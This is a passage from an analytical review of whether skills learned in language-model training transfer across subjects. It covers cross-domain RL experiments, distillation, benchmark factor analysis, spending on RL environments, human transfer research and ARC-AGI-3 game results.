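The two studies agree that mathematics training improves programming. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, it raised the score from 29.7 to 40.6 per cent in the experiment by Huan and colleagues and from 17.5 to 20.3 per cent in the one by Hu and colleagues. The studies disagree about tasks less closely related to mathematics, but they tested different ones. Following instructions and answering questions about a passage mostly require a model to follow the prompt. Tasks in medicine, law and finance also require knowledge that mathematics training does not supply. The most similar tests were two sets of medical exam questions, on which the first study found a gain of 2.6 points and the second a loss of 2.8.

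The studies also measure improvement differently. Huan and colleagues average relative gains, which gives great weight to tests with low starting scores. Hu and colleagues average changes in percentage points and give more weight to tests with more questions. When they recalculated their comparison of 18 models using relative gains, the average loss outside the training subjects became a large gain, though still smaller than the gain within those subjects. A few models had scored almost nothing before training. After training on code, one of them rose from 4.3 to 64.7 per cent on a test of checking claims against tables.

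The starting model probably matters most. Qwen3-14B-Base had never been separately trained to answer questions, so RL on mathematics could teach it to do that as well as mathematics. DeepSeek's small model had already learned to answer questions. The second study supports this explanation. When Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics run on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a Meta assistant without special training in reasoning, scores outside mathematics rose by 1.41 points. Its score on the medical exam rose from 20.1 to 53.5 per cent, while its score on simple programming problems fell from 56.1 to 39.5 per cent. Mathematics problems can't have taught it that much medicine, so it more likely learned to think before answering, or to answer in the required form.

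So the larger gains in the first study are real, but a model may get many of them only once. If a model already reasons at length and answers clearly, training it on mathematics helps less outside mathematics and closely related subjects.

### Does transfer depend on pretraining?

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) extended the controlled design to six subjects. They assembled 92,000 problems with checkable answers in mathematics, code, science, logic (puzzles), simulation (predicting what a program will do without running it) and tables (answering questions from tabular data). They trained copies of two Qwen2.5 base models, with 7 and 32 billion weights, each on 3,000 problems from a single subject.

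The models improved at mathematics, code and science when they trained on other subjects. They improved little at logic, simulation and table problems unless they trained on those directly. The pattern was much the same in the larger and smaller models. Cheng and colleagues suggest that pretraining explains the difference. Models see enormous amounts of mathematics, code and science in pretraining, so RL on almost any subject can draw out skills they already have. They see far fewer logic grids, so they must learn to solve them during RL.

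Some other findings support this. Cheng and colleagues cite experiments in which Qwen models improved at mathematics even when the rewards were random or wrong, which is hard to explain unless the ability was there beforehand. Other families of models responded much less. In their own tests, the 7-billion-weight base model caught up with its trained version on contest mathematics when both had 64 attempts at each problem, but it did not catch up on logic puzzles. (Whether RL adds abilities within a subject is a separate dispute.)

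But they did not measure how much of each subject was in the models' pretraining data, and they offer the explanation only as a hypothesis. Two of their results fit it poorly. Simulation involves reading code, which is common in pretraining data, yet models needed training on simulation itself to improve at it. And within mathematics and code, training on other subjects improved scores on the easier tests much more than on the hardest ones. Pretraining covers each subject as a whole, so difficulty must matter too. Perhaps RL on other subjects makes a model more reliable at things it can nearly do already, which would include easy algebra but not logic grids.

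Answer formats may also exaggerate the contrast. On "zebra" puzzles, where the solver works out who lives in which house and owns which pet, a 7-billion-weight model trained on all six subjects scored 39.4 per cent. Three rival models trained mainly on mathematics or science scored 1 per cent or less. The test gives credit for partly correct grids, so even random answers should earn some credit. The near-zero scores therefore suggest that the rival models rarely produced a grid the marking program could read.

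A better test would vary the pretraining. Researchers could pretrain two copies of an open model such as Olmo 3, adding many logic puzzles to the training text of one, and then give both copies RL on mathematics only. If Cheng and colleagues are right, the copy pretrained with the puzzles should improve at them much more.

They did test the effect of difficulty within the training data. They trained one copy of the model on all the mathematics problems and another on only the harder ones. The second copy scored higher on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest (21.7 per cent, against 15.8 for the first) but lower on a set of simple programming problems (73.1 per cent, against 82.3). A developer who wants the best contest results might therefore choose training that transfers worse, the kind of over-specialisation Branwen warned of.

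Models trained on all six subjects together did about as well in each subject as models trained on that subject alone, and sometimes better. This mainly shows that the subjects don't interfere with one another. On two tests outside the six subjects, the 7-billion-weight model trained on all six did slightly worse than a rival trained mostly on science and mathematics. At 32 billion weights, the model trained on all six came first on both tests, though on one by only 0.18 points.

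### Mathematical skill from prompts without mathematics

Some results look like spectacular transfer but have another cause. Li, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, found that a small model could become much better at mathematics while it practised only on code, science or instruction-following prompts. They used on-policy distillation, in which one model, the student, learns from another, the teacher. The student writes its own answer to each prompt, and the teacher grades every token of it. The grade is

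A = log π_teacher(token) − log π_student(token)

If the student gave a token a probability of 10 per cent and the teacher would have given it 40 per cent, the grade is log 4, or about 1.4, and training makes that token more likely. If the teacher would have given it a lower probability than the student did, training makes it less likely. In both cases, the grade is calculated without checking whether the final answer is right.

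Whether the teacher's answers were right made little difference. In mathematics, problems that the teacher had failed in all four attempts were as useful for training as problems that it always solved. Primary-school problems still gave over 80 per cent of the usual gain. The student was learning the teacher's general way of reasoning, which almost any text could convey.

The student's added ability in mathematics came from the teacher, which had usually acquired it through earlier training in mathematics. If practice on code had itself improved the student's mathematics, the student should have improved no matter which teacher graded it. Instead, its scores followed the teacher's. One teacher, JustRL, was strong in mathematics but weaker in science than the student. Training with it lowered the student's science score, whether the training prompts were about mathematics or science.

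Li and colleagues also trained students with two teachers at once. In one experiment, a model called Light-R1-14B graded the mathematics prompts and Polaris-7B graded the science and instruction-following prompts. Increasing the share of mathematics prompts made the student worse on all four mathematics tests. Polaris-7B is excellent at mathematics, and it graded a smaller share of the prompts when more of them were mathematics.

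Polaris-7B also had the advantage of being built from the same model that served as the student. A teacher with this shared origin brought the student close to its own level even in subjects missing from the prompts. Teachers with a different origin improved the student mainly in the subject of the prompts, even when they were stronger. Li and colleagues suggest that a student can come to match a closely related teacher overall, so that correcting its code also brings its mathematics closer to the teacher's.

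Many developers now use distillation, so if a company's new model improves in subjects that its latest prompts did not cover, the ability may have come from a teacher that trained on them rather than from transfer. On-policy distillation is also relevant to the contrast between SFT and RL. It is a kind of imitation, but the student trains on its own text, and its abilities can spread widely. This fits the idea that SFT does harm because the model trains on text it did not write, though Li and colleagues did not set out to test this.

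### Larger models and many environments

Bigger models might transfer more of what they learn, but there is little public evidence on this. The controlled runs described above used models with at most 32 billion weights, and leading companies do not publish such experiments on their best models. Hu and colleagues compared smaller and larger released models from the same families and found no consistent trend. In one family, performance outside the training subjects rose by 4.0 points at 1.5 billion weights but fell by 5.7 at 14 billion. In another, it rose by 2.6 points at 3 billion weights and by 24.3 at 14 billion.

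Newer studies have worked harder to vary the training. They train models as agents, which act over many steps in simulated settings called environments, such as an online shop or a computer terminal. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that most models trained in one environment also improved in unfamiliar ones, but by less than in their own. Some scores fell sharply, however. After training in BabyAI, a simple grid world where an agent carries out instructions, models with 7 billion weights scored 10.25 on WebShop, a simulated online shop, down from 28.59.

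Training on one kind of problem helps most with similar ones. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), researchers trained a model with 4 billion weights in six social settings. Practice at haggling in one marketplace raised its score in another from 0.174 to 0.491, and practice in the second raised its score in the first from 0.318 to 0.502. Practice at scheduling made it much worse at haggling and at job interviews. The model may have learned to look for times that suit everyone and then given way too easily on price, but the study does not establish this.

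*Gym-V* (2026), a study of visual puzzles and games, suggests that such losses occur because training can teach a model a default strategy that works in one environment and fails in the next. The adults in the water-jar experiment similarly kept using the long recipe. Training on a broad range of puzzles transferred better than training on a narrow range, where a model can more often keep using a strategy that happens to work. Training on games that lasted several turns transferred less than training on single puzzles.

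Far transfer sometimes appears even after narrow training. *Connect the Dots* (2026) reports preliminary results in which a model with 8 billion weights did better in an alchemy game and a simulated computer terminal after training on sequences of tasks from a grid-navigation game with obscured rules. The training aimed to make the model use what it had learned from earlier tasks in a sequence, so what transferred may have been an ability to learn from experience rather than skill at navigation.

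*CrossEnv* (2026) tested transfer after training models on tasks that spanned several environments. Models of three sizes improved on combinations of environments they had not seen together in training. They also improved on tasks of 16 to 28 steps after training on tasks of at most 14, though the gains varied with model size. On outside tests, the two sizes examined improved on average even on the tasks least like their training, and more similar tasks did not reliably show larger gains. The models may therefore have learned something that nearly all such tasks require, such as keeping track of what they have done and what remains.

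## Is all-round ability a sign of transfer or of training on everything?

The best models do well on tests of mathematics, programming, law, medicine and many other subjects, and a model that beats its rivals on one test usually beats them on most others. We would expect this if training in one field helped in the rest, but also if developers simply trained each new model on more of everything, so we can't tell from the scores whether skills transfer. The companies' spending choices are better evidence. They suggest that transfer is incomplete, but they don't suggest that it is weak.

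### Five invented models

Suppose a company releases five models, one a year, and tests each in three subjects. The scores here are made up.

| Model | Mathematics | Programming | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 45 |
| B | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| C | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| D | 50 | 50 | 55 |
| E | 60 | 70 | 60 |

Mathematics has a correlation of 0.9 with each of the other subjects, and programming has one of 0.8 with law, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Researchers often summarise such a pattern by principal component analysis. This finds the weighted sum of the scores, the first component, that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. If every test is first put on the same scale, the component's share of the variance is

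share = λ₁ / K

where K is the number of tests and λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of correlations. For three unrelated tests λ₁ is 1 and the share is a third; for three tests in perfect agreement it is 3 and the share is 100 per cent. Here λ₁ is about 2.73, so a single number for each model accounts for 91 per cent of the variation.

These scores have two possible explanations. The company may have improved a general reasoning skill, which raised all three. Or it may have bought new mathematics problems, programs and legal cases to train each release, and each kind of material helped only in its own subject. We can't tell from the correlations which is right, because both explanations produce the same scores.

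The company could distinguish between the two explanations by changing the training in only one subject. For example, it could train model A further on mathematics alone until it scores 60 in that subject. Model A's law score should then rise close to model E's 60 if a general skill was responsible, or stay at about 45 if the subjects are separate. The company could also rebuild model E without the new legal material and see whether its law score still rises. The single-subject experiments on small models took the first approach, and their results fell between the two predictions, since training on mathematics helped with programming but hardly with law.

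### What real test scores have in common

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, analysed 77 base models on eight tests ranging from common sense to programming. The first component, which is roughly an average of all the scores, held nearly 80 per cent of the variance, and the first three together held about 97 per cent. Within a family of models built in the same way at different sizes, the first component followed

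S ≈ θ · log C + ν

where S is a model's score on the component, C is the computing used to train it, and θ and ν are constants for the family. A family with a higher θ gains more ability from each doubling of computing. Using components like this one, Ruan and colleagues could predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent from the results of weaker models. This is useful for forecasting, but a larger model learns more from its training text on every subject at once, so it doesn't tell us which of the two histories is true.

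Later analyses also find one large component. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explains 75 per cent of the variance across 156 models and ten tests. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the share is only about half, probably because its collection of tests is more varied and includes games, video and computer use. Models that rank high on tests in one field still tend to rank high in others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between tests from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, compared with 0.79 between tests in the same category.

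Some of this agreement arises only because later models are better at everything. In the invented example, the mathematics score rises by exactly ten points with each release, so release order predicts it exactly. If we subtract what release order predicts from the programming and law scores, the correlation between the remainders is about −0.05, so those two scores were correlated only because both rose over time.

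*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) made this correction for 96 configurations of recent models on twelve tests. The first factor's share of the tests' shared variance fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. The size of the fall is very uncertain, with an interval from −5.3 to 32.7 points, but a strong general factor seems to remain. That factor could still come from training on everything, since a company with more money than its rivals can buy more data in every field in the same year.

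There is limited evidence that models can be good at some tasks without being equally good at others. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that the first component's share of the variation in scores on four tests fell from 92 per cent among models of 2023 and early 2024 to 64 per cent among those released after reasoning models arrived. Specialised training could have caused the fall, but the first group had only eight models and the second only four. Epoch AI found a second, much smaller component that it calls "Claudiness", because Anthropic's Claude models of the time scored highest on it. They were good at acting as agents and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and this did not make its models exceptional at mathematics. Epoch AI treats this as slight evidence that developers must work on each ability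 separately. The evidence is slight because the component was barely larger than random data would produce.

Epoch AI also suggests testing models on an unusual task that no developer has trained on, to see whether scores on it correlate with the general component. Such a task is hard to identify because developers keep their training data secret.

### What the companies' spending shows

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel describes a supply chain of firms that sell AI companies environments where models practise using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. People don't need to rehearse every piece of software they might use. He argues that this practice is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't. He quotes Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, on the billions of dollars spent paying doctors and other experts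 to write out questions and reasoning. Millidge compares this to the era of expert systems, when companies paid experts to put their knowledge directly into programs, and says it moved him slightly towards longer timelines.

One reply is that the companies only need this training to build an automated AI researcher, which will then discover how to make models learn properly. Patel finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve that problem. Besides, an AI researcher doesn't need to use PowerPoint like a consultant, so the companies must be buying that training for another reason.

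Patel takes more seriously the reply that teaching a skill once, before release, is cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it. He accepts this for browsers and other common tools, but thinks most jobs depend on things people learn in a particular workplace. His example is a biologist who looks at slides and decides whether a dot is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher told her it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel answers that human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a new training programme for the way each laboratory prepares its slides.

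He is right about the spending. For *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry and found that office work, such as filing reports and using the sales software Salesforce, had become a major area of growth after mathematics and coding. They also cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. The market was still growing in July 2026, when Dina (2026), in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*, reported that one environment company had raised money partly from insiders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In the talk *The RL Environment Land Grab*, the venture investor Zhan puts the leading companies' budgets for environments in the billions.

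But a company may buy specific training even if it expects a lot of transfer. Suppose practice with browsers raises a model's success rate at spreadsheet work from 40 to 60 per cent, and practice with spreadsheets would raise it to 90. The transfer is substantial, but a company with accountants among its customers will still pay for the spreadsheet training. Similarly, airlines train experienced pilots on each new type of aircraft even though most of their skill carries over. Epoch AI considers the spending stronger evidence for separate abilities than the test scores, but accepts that reinforcement learning might still generalise very well.

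So Patel's argument counts against the view that models already learn new tools as easily as people do, but it is weak evidence about how well skills transfer. To judge that, we would want to know whether each new skill takes less practice than the last. If skills transfer well, a model that has practised with a hundred office programs should need far less practice with the next one. Only the AI companies are in a position to measure this.

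### Mechanize's prediction

If present environments transfer poorly, that may be because there are too few of them. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (June 2025) argued this in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, written for their company, Mechanize. Before GPT-3, developers fine-tuned language models separately for each task. GPT-3 was trained on such varied text that it could often do a new task when given a few examples. Barnett and colleagues expected the same of reinforcement learning, with training across thousands of varied environments producing models that adapt quickly to entirely new tasks.

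They estimated how much practice this would take. DeepSeek's R1 trained on roughly 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person about six years without a break at five minutes each. Its reinforcement learning used about 6 × 10²³ computing operations. Leading companies use roughly a thousand times as much computation for pretraining. Reinforcement learning on that scale would need about 6,000 years of tasks at the same ratio, so they estimated that it would take around 10,000 years of practice.

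Nobody could write that many tasks from scratch, so they proposed "replication training", in which a model must rebuild existing software from a detailed specification. Grading is simple in principle, because the copy either behaves like the original or it doesn't. They admitted that good tests are laborious to write and that the tasks are somewhat artificial. They also doubted that the method would be enough to automate all work, since even an excellent programmer may be bad at management.

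The number of environments has grown much as Mechanize predicted. Alibaba's Qwen team reported running 20,000 in parallel for one coding model, and the Chinese company MiniMax reported hundreds of thousands for another, though such figures may count many copies of similar tasks. The Qwen team also says most of a later model's improvement after pretraining came from adding nearly every task and environment it could think of. That fits Mechanize's prediction, but we would also expect it if each environment taught only its own skill.

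Evidence for the general ability is thinner. In *EnterpriseGym Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a model in one detailed simulation of a customer-support department. Its success rate on tasks held back from training rose from 25.37 to 36.76 per cent, but these tasks came from the same simulated department, so the gain is near transfer at best. The team also claims gains elsewhere, but it works for Surge AI, which builds such environments. Microsoft's *Echoverse*, from July 2026, favours realism over numbers and has just twelve training worlds. One of them drills models on date pickers, the small calendars on booking sites, which is the kind of training that Patel finds telling.

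As of May, Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, had still seen no compelling evidence that reinforcement learning generalises widely. He notes that, by Mechanize's own description, one engineer spends a week building each environment to fix one failure seen in a leading model. He also thinks AI companies would have demonstrated broad transfer by now if they had it, and complains that Amodei kept drawing analogies with GPT-2-era pretraining when Patel pressed him on this. Reed's inference is reasonable but not strong, because the companies keep most details of their training secret. GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar games may be the ability that Mechanize predicted, but outsiders can't tell whether varied environments produced it.

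Mechanize, which still concentrates on software engineering, now sells training environments to leading AI companies, so it profits if developers believe its prediction. Patel, whose argument supports the opposite conclusion, is one of its investors.

### Attached tools and integrated skills

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research describes two extremes for a model that is far better than people at a narrow task, such as writing CUDA kernels (small programs that run on graphics chips). At one extreme, the skill works like a separate, weak AI attached to the model. The model can use it easily but can't apply the knowledge in it to anything else. At the other extreme, the model writes superb kernels by combining general ability with learned strategies, which it can apply to quite different problems after very little practice.

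The two models could score the same on kernels, so telling them apart would take other tests. If the skill is like an attached tool, developers should be able to train a small model on kernels alone and have it write them nearly as well, even though it is weak at everything else. If the skill is integrated, the small model should either write much worse kernels or be quite capable in general. A second test would compare how fast two copies of a model learn a new subject when only one of them has trained on kernels.

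Greenblatt thinks most of current models' skills are much closer to attached tools, especially the skills they have trained on heavily. He expects this to change as models improve, and to have changed greatly by the time AI can do virtually all intellectual work. Even then, he expects models to be somewhat worse than people at integrating what they learn, and to make up for it by working faster, knowing more and running as many copies.

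He bases his forecast mostly on a general impression of how models have improved. In the discussion that followed, one participant doubted that OpenAI's o3 was much better than its predecessors at anything it had not trained on. The most likely exception was GeoGuessr, a game in which players work out where a photograph was taken, but OpenAI could easily have trained o3 for that too, because the web has many photographs labelled with their locations.

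### Do people transfer what they learn?

Far transfer is weak in people too, although Sutskever and Patel both compare models unfavourably with them. In 1901, Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had people practise estimating the areas of rectangles until they were much better at it. When tested on larger areas and other shapes, the same people had improved much less. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practising one task helps with another only to the extent that the tasks share the same elements.

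More recently, Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet reviewed research on chess lessons and memory training. Children who take chess lessons often do somewhat better at mathematics, but most studies compared them with children who had no new activity, so the novelty and attention might explain the gain. When Sala and Gobet compared chess with lessons in draughts or Go, they found no advantage for chess. Memory training made people better at similar memory exercises, but it had almost no effect on their reasoning or schoolwork once the comparison group also had something to practise.

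Good chess players are often good at other things, but this doesn't show that chess skill transfers. Clever children may be more likely to take up chess and keep playing, which would produce the same correlation. Psychologists have found correlations between nearly all mental tests, and Krakauer says the first component usually accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance in people's scores. The figures for models are higher, but they are not evidence that models are more general than people, because those studies pool models from very different stages of development.

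The correlations between human test scores also don't prove that there is one general ability. Krakauer mentions two other explanations. Each test may draw on many small mental processes, some of them shared with other tests, or different abilities may help one another grow during childhood. The first would explain why mathematics helps models more with programming than with law. The second is a kind of transfer, but it takes years and would hardly show up after a few months of chess lessons.

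These findings undermine the claim that people generalise better, if that means that practising one skill improves others. A model that learns mathematics and gets no better at finance is failing at something people also find hard. The findings are much weaker evidence against the claim that people learn new skills from little experience, which is what Patel means when he says that workers pick up a job without special training. But neither people nor models start as beginners, because an adult has decades of varied experience and a model has trained on an enormous amount of text. A fair test would give an experienced office worker and a model the same unfamiliar program and count how many attempts each needs to become good at it.

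## Can models master tasks unlike anything they were trained on?

The best models can now learn some unfamiliar tasks from less experience than most people need, though the clearest evidence comes from small games with fixed rules. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of new games and won in fewer moves than the typical person tested. This is better evidence of generality than a high score in mathematics, which a company can get by buying more mathematics problems to train on. But the models have not improved as much at other work as they have at the games, and they still make mistakes counting objects in a photograph.

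### Skill and intelligence

François Chollet designed the ARC puzzles around a distinction between skill and intelligence that he drew in his 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He defined skill as how well a system does a task, and intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skill at unfamiliar tasks, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it needed. Suppose two people reach the same standard at a new card game, one after ten hands and the other after a thousand. They are equally skilled, but by Chollet's definition the first is more intelligent, unless she already knew a similar game.

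By supplying enough practice, a developer can therefore make a program highly skilled without making it very intelligent. In Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*, Greg Kamradt, president of ARC Prize, gives the example of programs that win at chess and Go but can't learn English. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) accordingly defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill that people can, as efficiently as they do.

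Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 has a few pairs of coloured grids. A rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules use only basic ideas such as objects and symmetry, and each puzzle has its own, so remembering other puzzles should not help. ARC-AGI-2 has the same format, but each puzzle combines several rules and takes people about 300 seconds instead of 30. Kamradt says that the average person scored 66 per cent on these puzzles, but that any five to ten people had all the right answers between them. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with games.

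Scores on the first test rose slowly. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20 per cent of the puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024, contestants reached 53.5 per cent with test-time training, in which a model trains briefly on material from each puzzle before answering it. OpenAI's o3 scored higher that December. On the second test, the best contest entry of 2025 scored 24.03 per cent, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). Contestants had limited computing power, and ARC Prize's *Results* shows that the largest commercial models have since done far better.

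| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Introduced** | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| **Task** | Infer a rule from pairs of grids | The same, with rules in combination | Work out an unexplained game by playing it |
| **Early result** | About 20% (contest winner, 2020) | 24% (contest winner, 2025) | 0.37% (best model, March 2026) |
| **GPT-6.2, November 2026** | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

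### A game without instructions

A person who opens the ARC-AGI-3 game with the code name tu93 sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. She gets no instructions on which cells she controls or how to win. Depending on the game, a player has up to five keys, an undo button and the option of clicking on a cell. She might press a key, see a patch of colour move and guess that she controls it. The game is a kind of maze with guards and moving patrols, but she has to discover that herself. Nothing moves until she acts, so she can think for as long as she likes.

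The first level of every game is easy enough that random play sometimes solves it, because it is meant to teach the controls. At least five more levels follow, and they require players to combine what they have learned so far. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They also tried to make the games different from one another. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate programs combined. To check that nobody could get past the later levels by luck, they had a program press keys at random for up to a million steps.

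The scoring follows Chollet's definition. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the rule for each level as

score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1

where h is the number of actions a person needed and a is the number the model needed. At launch, h came from the second-best of ten people playing the game for the first time. If that person needed 10 actions and the model needed 100, the model scores 1 per cent for the level. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason as long as it likes between them. The test therefore measures how much experience a model needs, but not how much computing.

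### GPT-6 Astra against 500 people

When ARC Prize released the games in March 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored highest, at 0.37 per cent, followed by GPT-5.4 at 0.26 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.25. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation argued that reasoning models can automate a field only if they already know a lot about it and can check their answers exactly. It thought people were different because their reasoning does not depend on knowledge of the field in the same way.

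In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software around the model. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and between moves it let Astra keep only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness lets a model use memory features that its developer built. For Astra, it preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condensed long histories to fit the model's input.

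The Provider Adapter made much more difference than extra reasoning did. TNW points out that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter and its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored with the Standard harness at maximum effort. At the "none" setting Astra had little reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain may have come from remembering more of the game.

ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public before launch, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. For each level, it calculated the median number of actions among players who finished. Astra, using the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, needed fewer actions than the median on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer on average. The median is an easier standard than the second-best of ten, but it leaves out everyone who failed to finish the level, so it probably represents people somewhat better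 than average at the game.

The leading models tend either to fail to understand a game or to understand it and then play about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had not expected this. In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), it hoped that the new scoring would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI learn, and predicted that people would remain more efficient, because even a model that eventually solved a game would probably have to explore much more than a person. That is still true of programs that try everything.

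Astra's notes and programs are hard to explain as recall of a memorised solution. In one game it recorded a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a shorthand it had made up for changing the lengths of coloured mechanisms. In a separate trial, where it could write and run programs, it built a maze solver for tu93, then added rules for combat and a model of how the patrols moved. It also wrote a program to compare its predictions with what happened. The human testers had no such tools, so their results can't be compared directly with this trial.

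### Do the games measure general ability?

Live Science reports that many researchers objected to the 99.9 per cent score because it depended on a harness that rival developers could not use. OpenAI had earlier objected to the Standard harness, with which Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8 per cent. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* argued that commercial developers adapt the harness to each model, so a generic one understates what a model can do. ARC Prize replied that its standard set-up exists to make comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

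Both are reasonable. The Standard harness is better for comparing models with each other, while the Provider Adapter is arguably better for comparing a model with people, who also remember what they were thinking a move ago. The Provider Adapter does not contain solutions to the games. Researchers had earlier given Claude Opus 4.6 a harness with hand-made strategies for one game, which raised its score on that game to 97.1 per cent but left it at 0 on an unfamiliar one. Astra's gain held across a set of games that ARC Prize had not published, so it must have come from something more general.

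Practice on similar tasks is harder to rule out. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer can have a model generate new puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. ARC Prize believes something like this happened with its first two tests, whether or not developers intended it. When it gave Gemini 3 Deep Think a puzzle as a grid of numbers, the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning. ARC uses those colours for those numbers, but the prompt didn't mention ARC or indicate which colour each number stood for.

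The later results point the same way. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5 per cent on the first test and 81.7 on the second but only 2.55 on the games. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5, 78.1 and 5.81. Perhaps these models had practised on grids, or perhaps the games need abilities that smaller models lack. Excellent results on one set of unfamiliar problems were a poor guide to results on the next, and Astra's results on the games may not predict how it would do on other unfamiliar problems. If OpenAI did train Astra on thousands of invented games, its success on new ones would still be transfer, but only near transfer. Outsiders would need control over the training data to find out, which is one attraction of models trained only on old texts.

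Astra's best run on the games was also expensive, at $18,817. ARC Prize made 135 games, 25 of them public demonstrations, so even if the run covered all the other 110, it cost about $170 a game. Human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted and another $5 if they completed it. This difference in cost matters to anyone who wants to replace a worker, but it is less relevant to whether a model can learn something new, especially as the price of computing falls.

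I would expect a large gain in general ability to appear in other tests too. 

So far, Astra's gains elsewhere have been much smaller. Live Science reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, gave it the same overall score as GPT-5.6 Sol and found it worse at customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. According to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, did no better than GPT-6 Astra on an index of coding work, and users complained that it got stuck in loops on long tasks. This is consistent with Chollet's distinction, since those tests mostly measure existing skills. But people who learn faster usually get better at their jobs too, so we might expect a model that learns faster to improve on these tests as well.

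The games are also much simpler than most work. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, and every level has a definite end. A new employee may have to deal with colleagues who change their minds and goals that nobody has stated clearly. ARC Prize acknowledges these limits. It calls Astra's results meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra is AGI, and it said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. This caution seems right, but the results do undermine the foundation's argument from the spring that reasoning models cannot go far beyond what they know. Chollet has since brought his AGI forecast forward.

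### Familiar problems with small changes

Other researchers have tested generalisation by altering familiar problems. A model should cope with the changes if it has learned a method rather than memorised answers. *GSM-Symbolic*, published in October 2024 by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, turned 100 school word problems into templates and filled in new names and numbers. Models' scores varied between versions of the same problem, and they fell when only the numbers changed.

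Adding irrelevant details lowered scores more, by up to 65 per cent, though the strongest models lost much less than the weakest. In one problem, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

In June 2025, another group at Apple, which included Mirzadeh, published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models solved small versions, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero, even when the researchers supplied the method. Near that point the models also began to reason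 less. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. He also argued that a model can't write out the 32,767 moves for 15 discs within its output limit, and reported that models did well when he asked instead for a program that prints the moves.

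The first objection is correct. The second explains failures only on the largest towers, because ten discs take 1,023 moves, or roughly 10,000 tokens, and the models could write 64,000. But a model may know the method and still make mistakes. If it gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time, it will complete all 1,023 moves without a mistake in only about 36 per cent of attempts. Giving it the method would not prevent these mistakes. The collapse is therefore weaker evidence that the models cannot generalise than the researchers thought, although it was a real limit on what those models could do unaided.

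Both studies describe models that developers have long since replaced. The newest test of this kind is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which Google DeepMind released on 24 November. The best five models answer 96 to 98 per cent of its elementary questions correctly on a single try, and three-quarters of those questions are variations on another question.

### Humanity's First Exam

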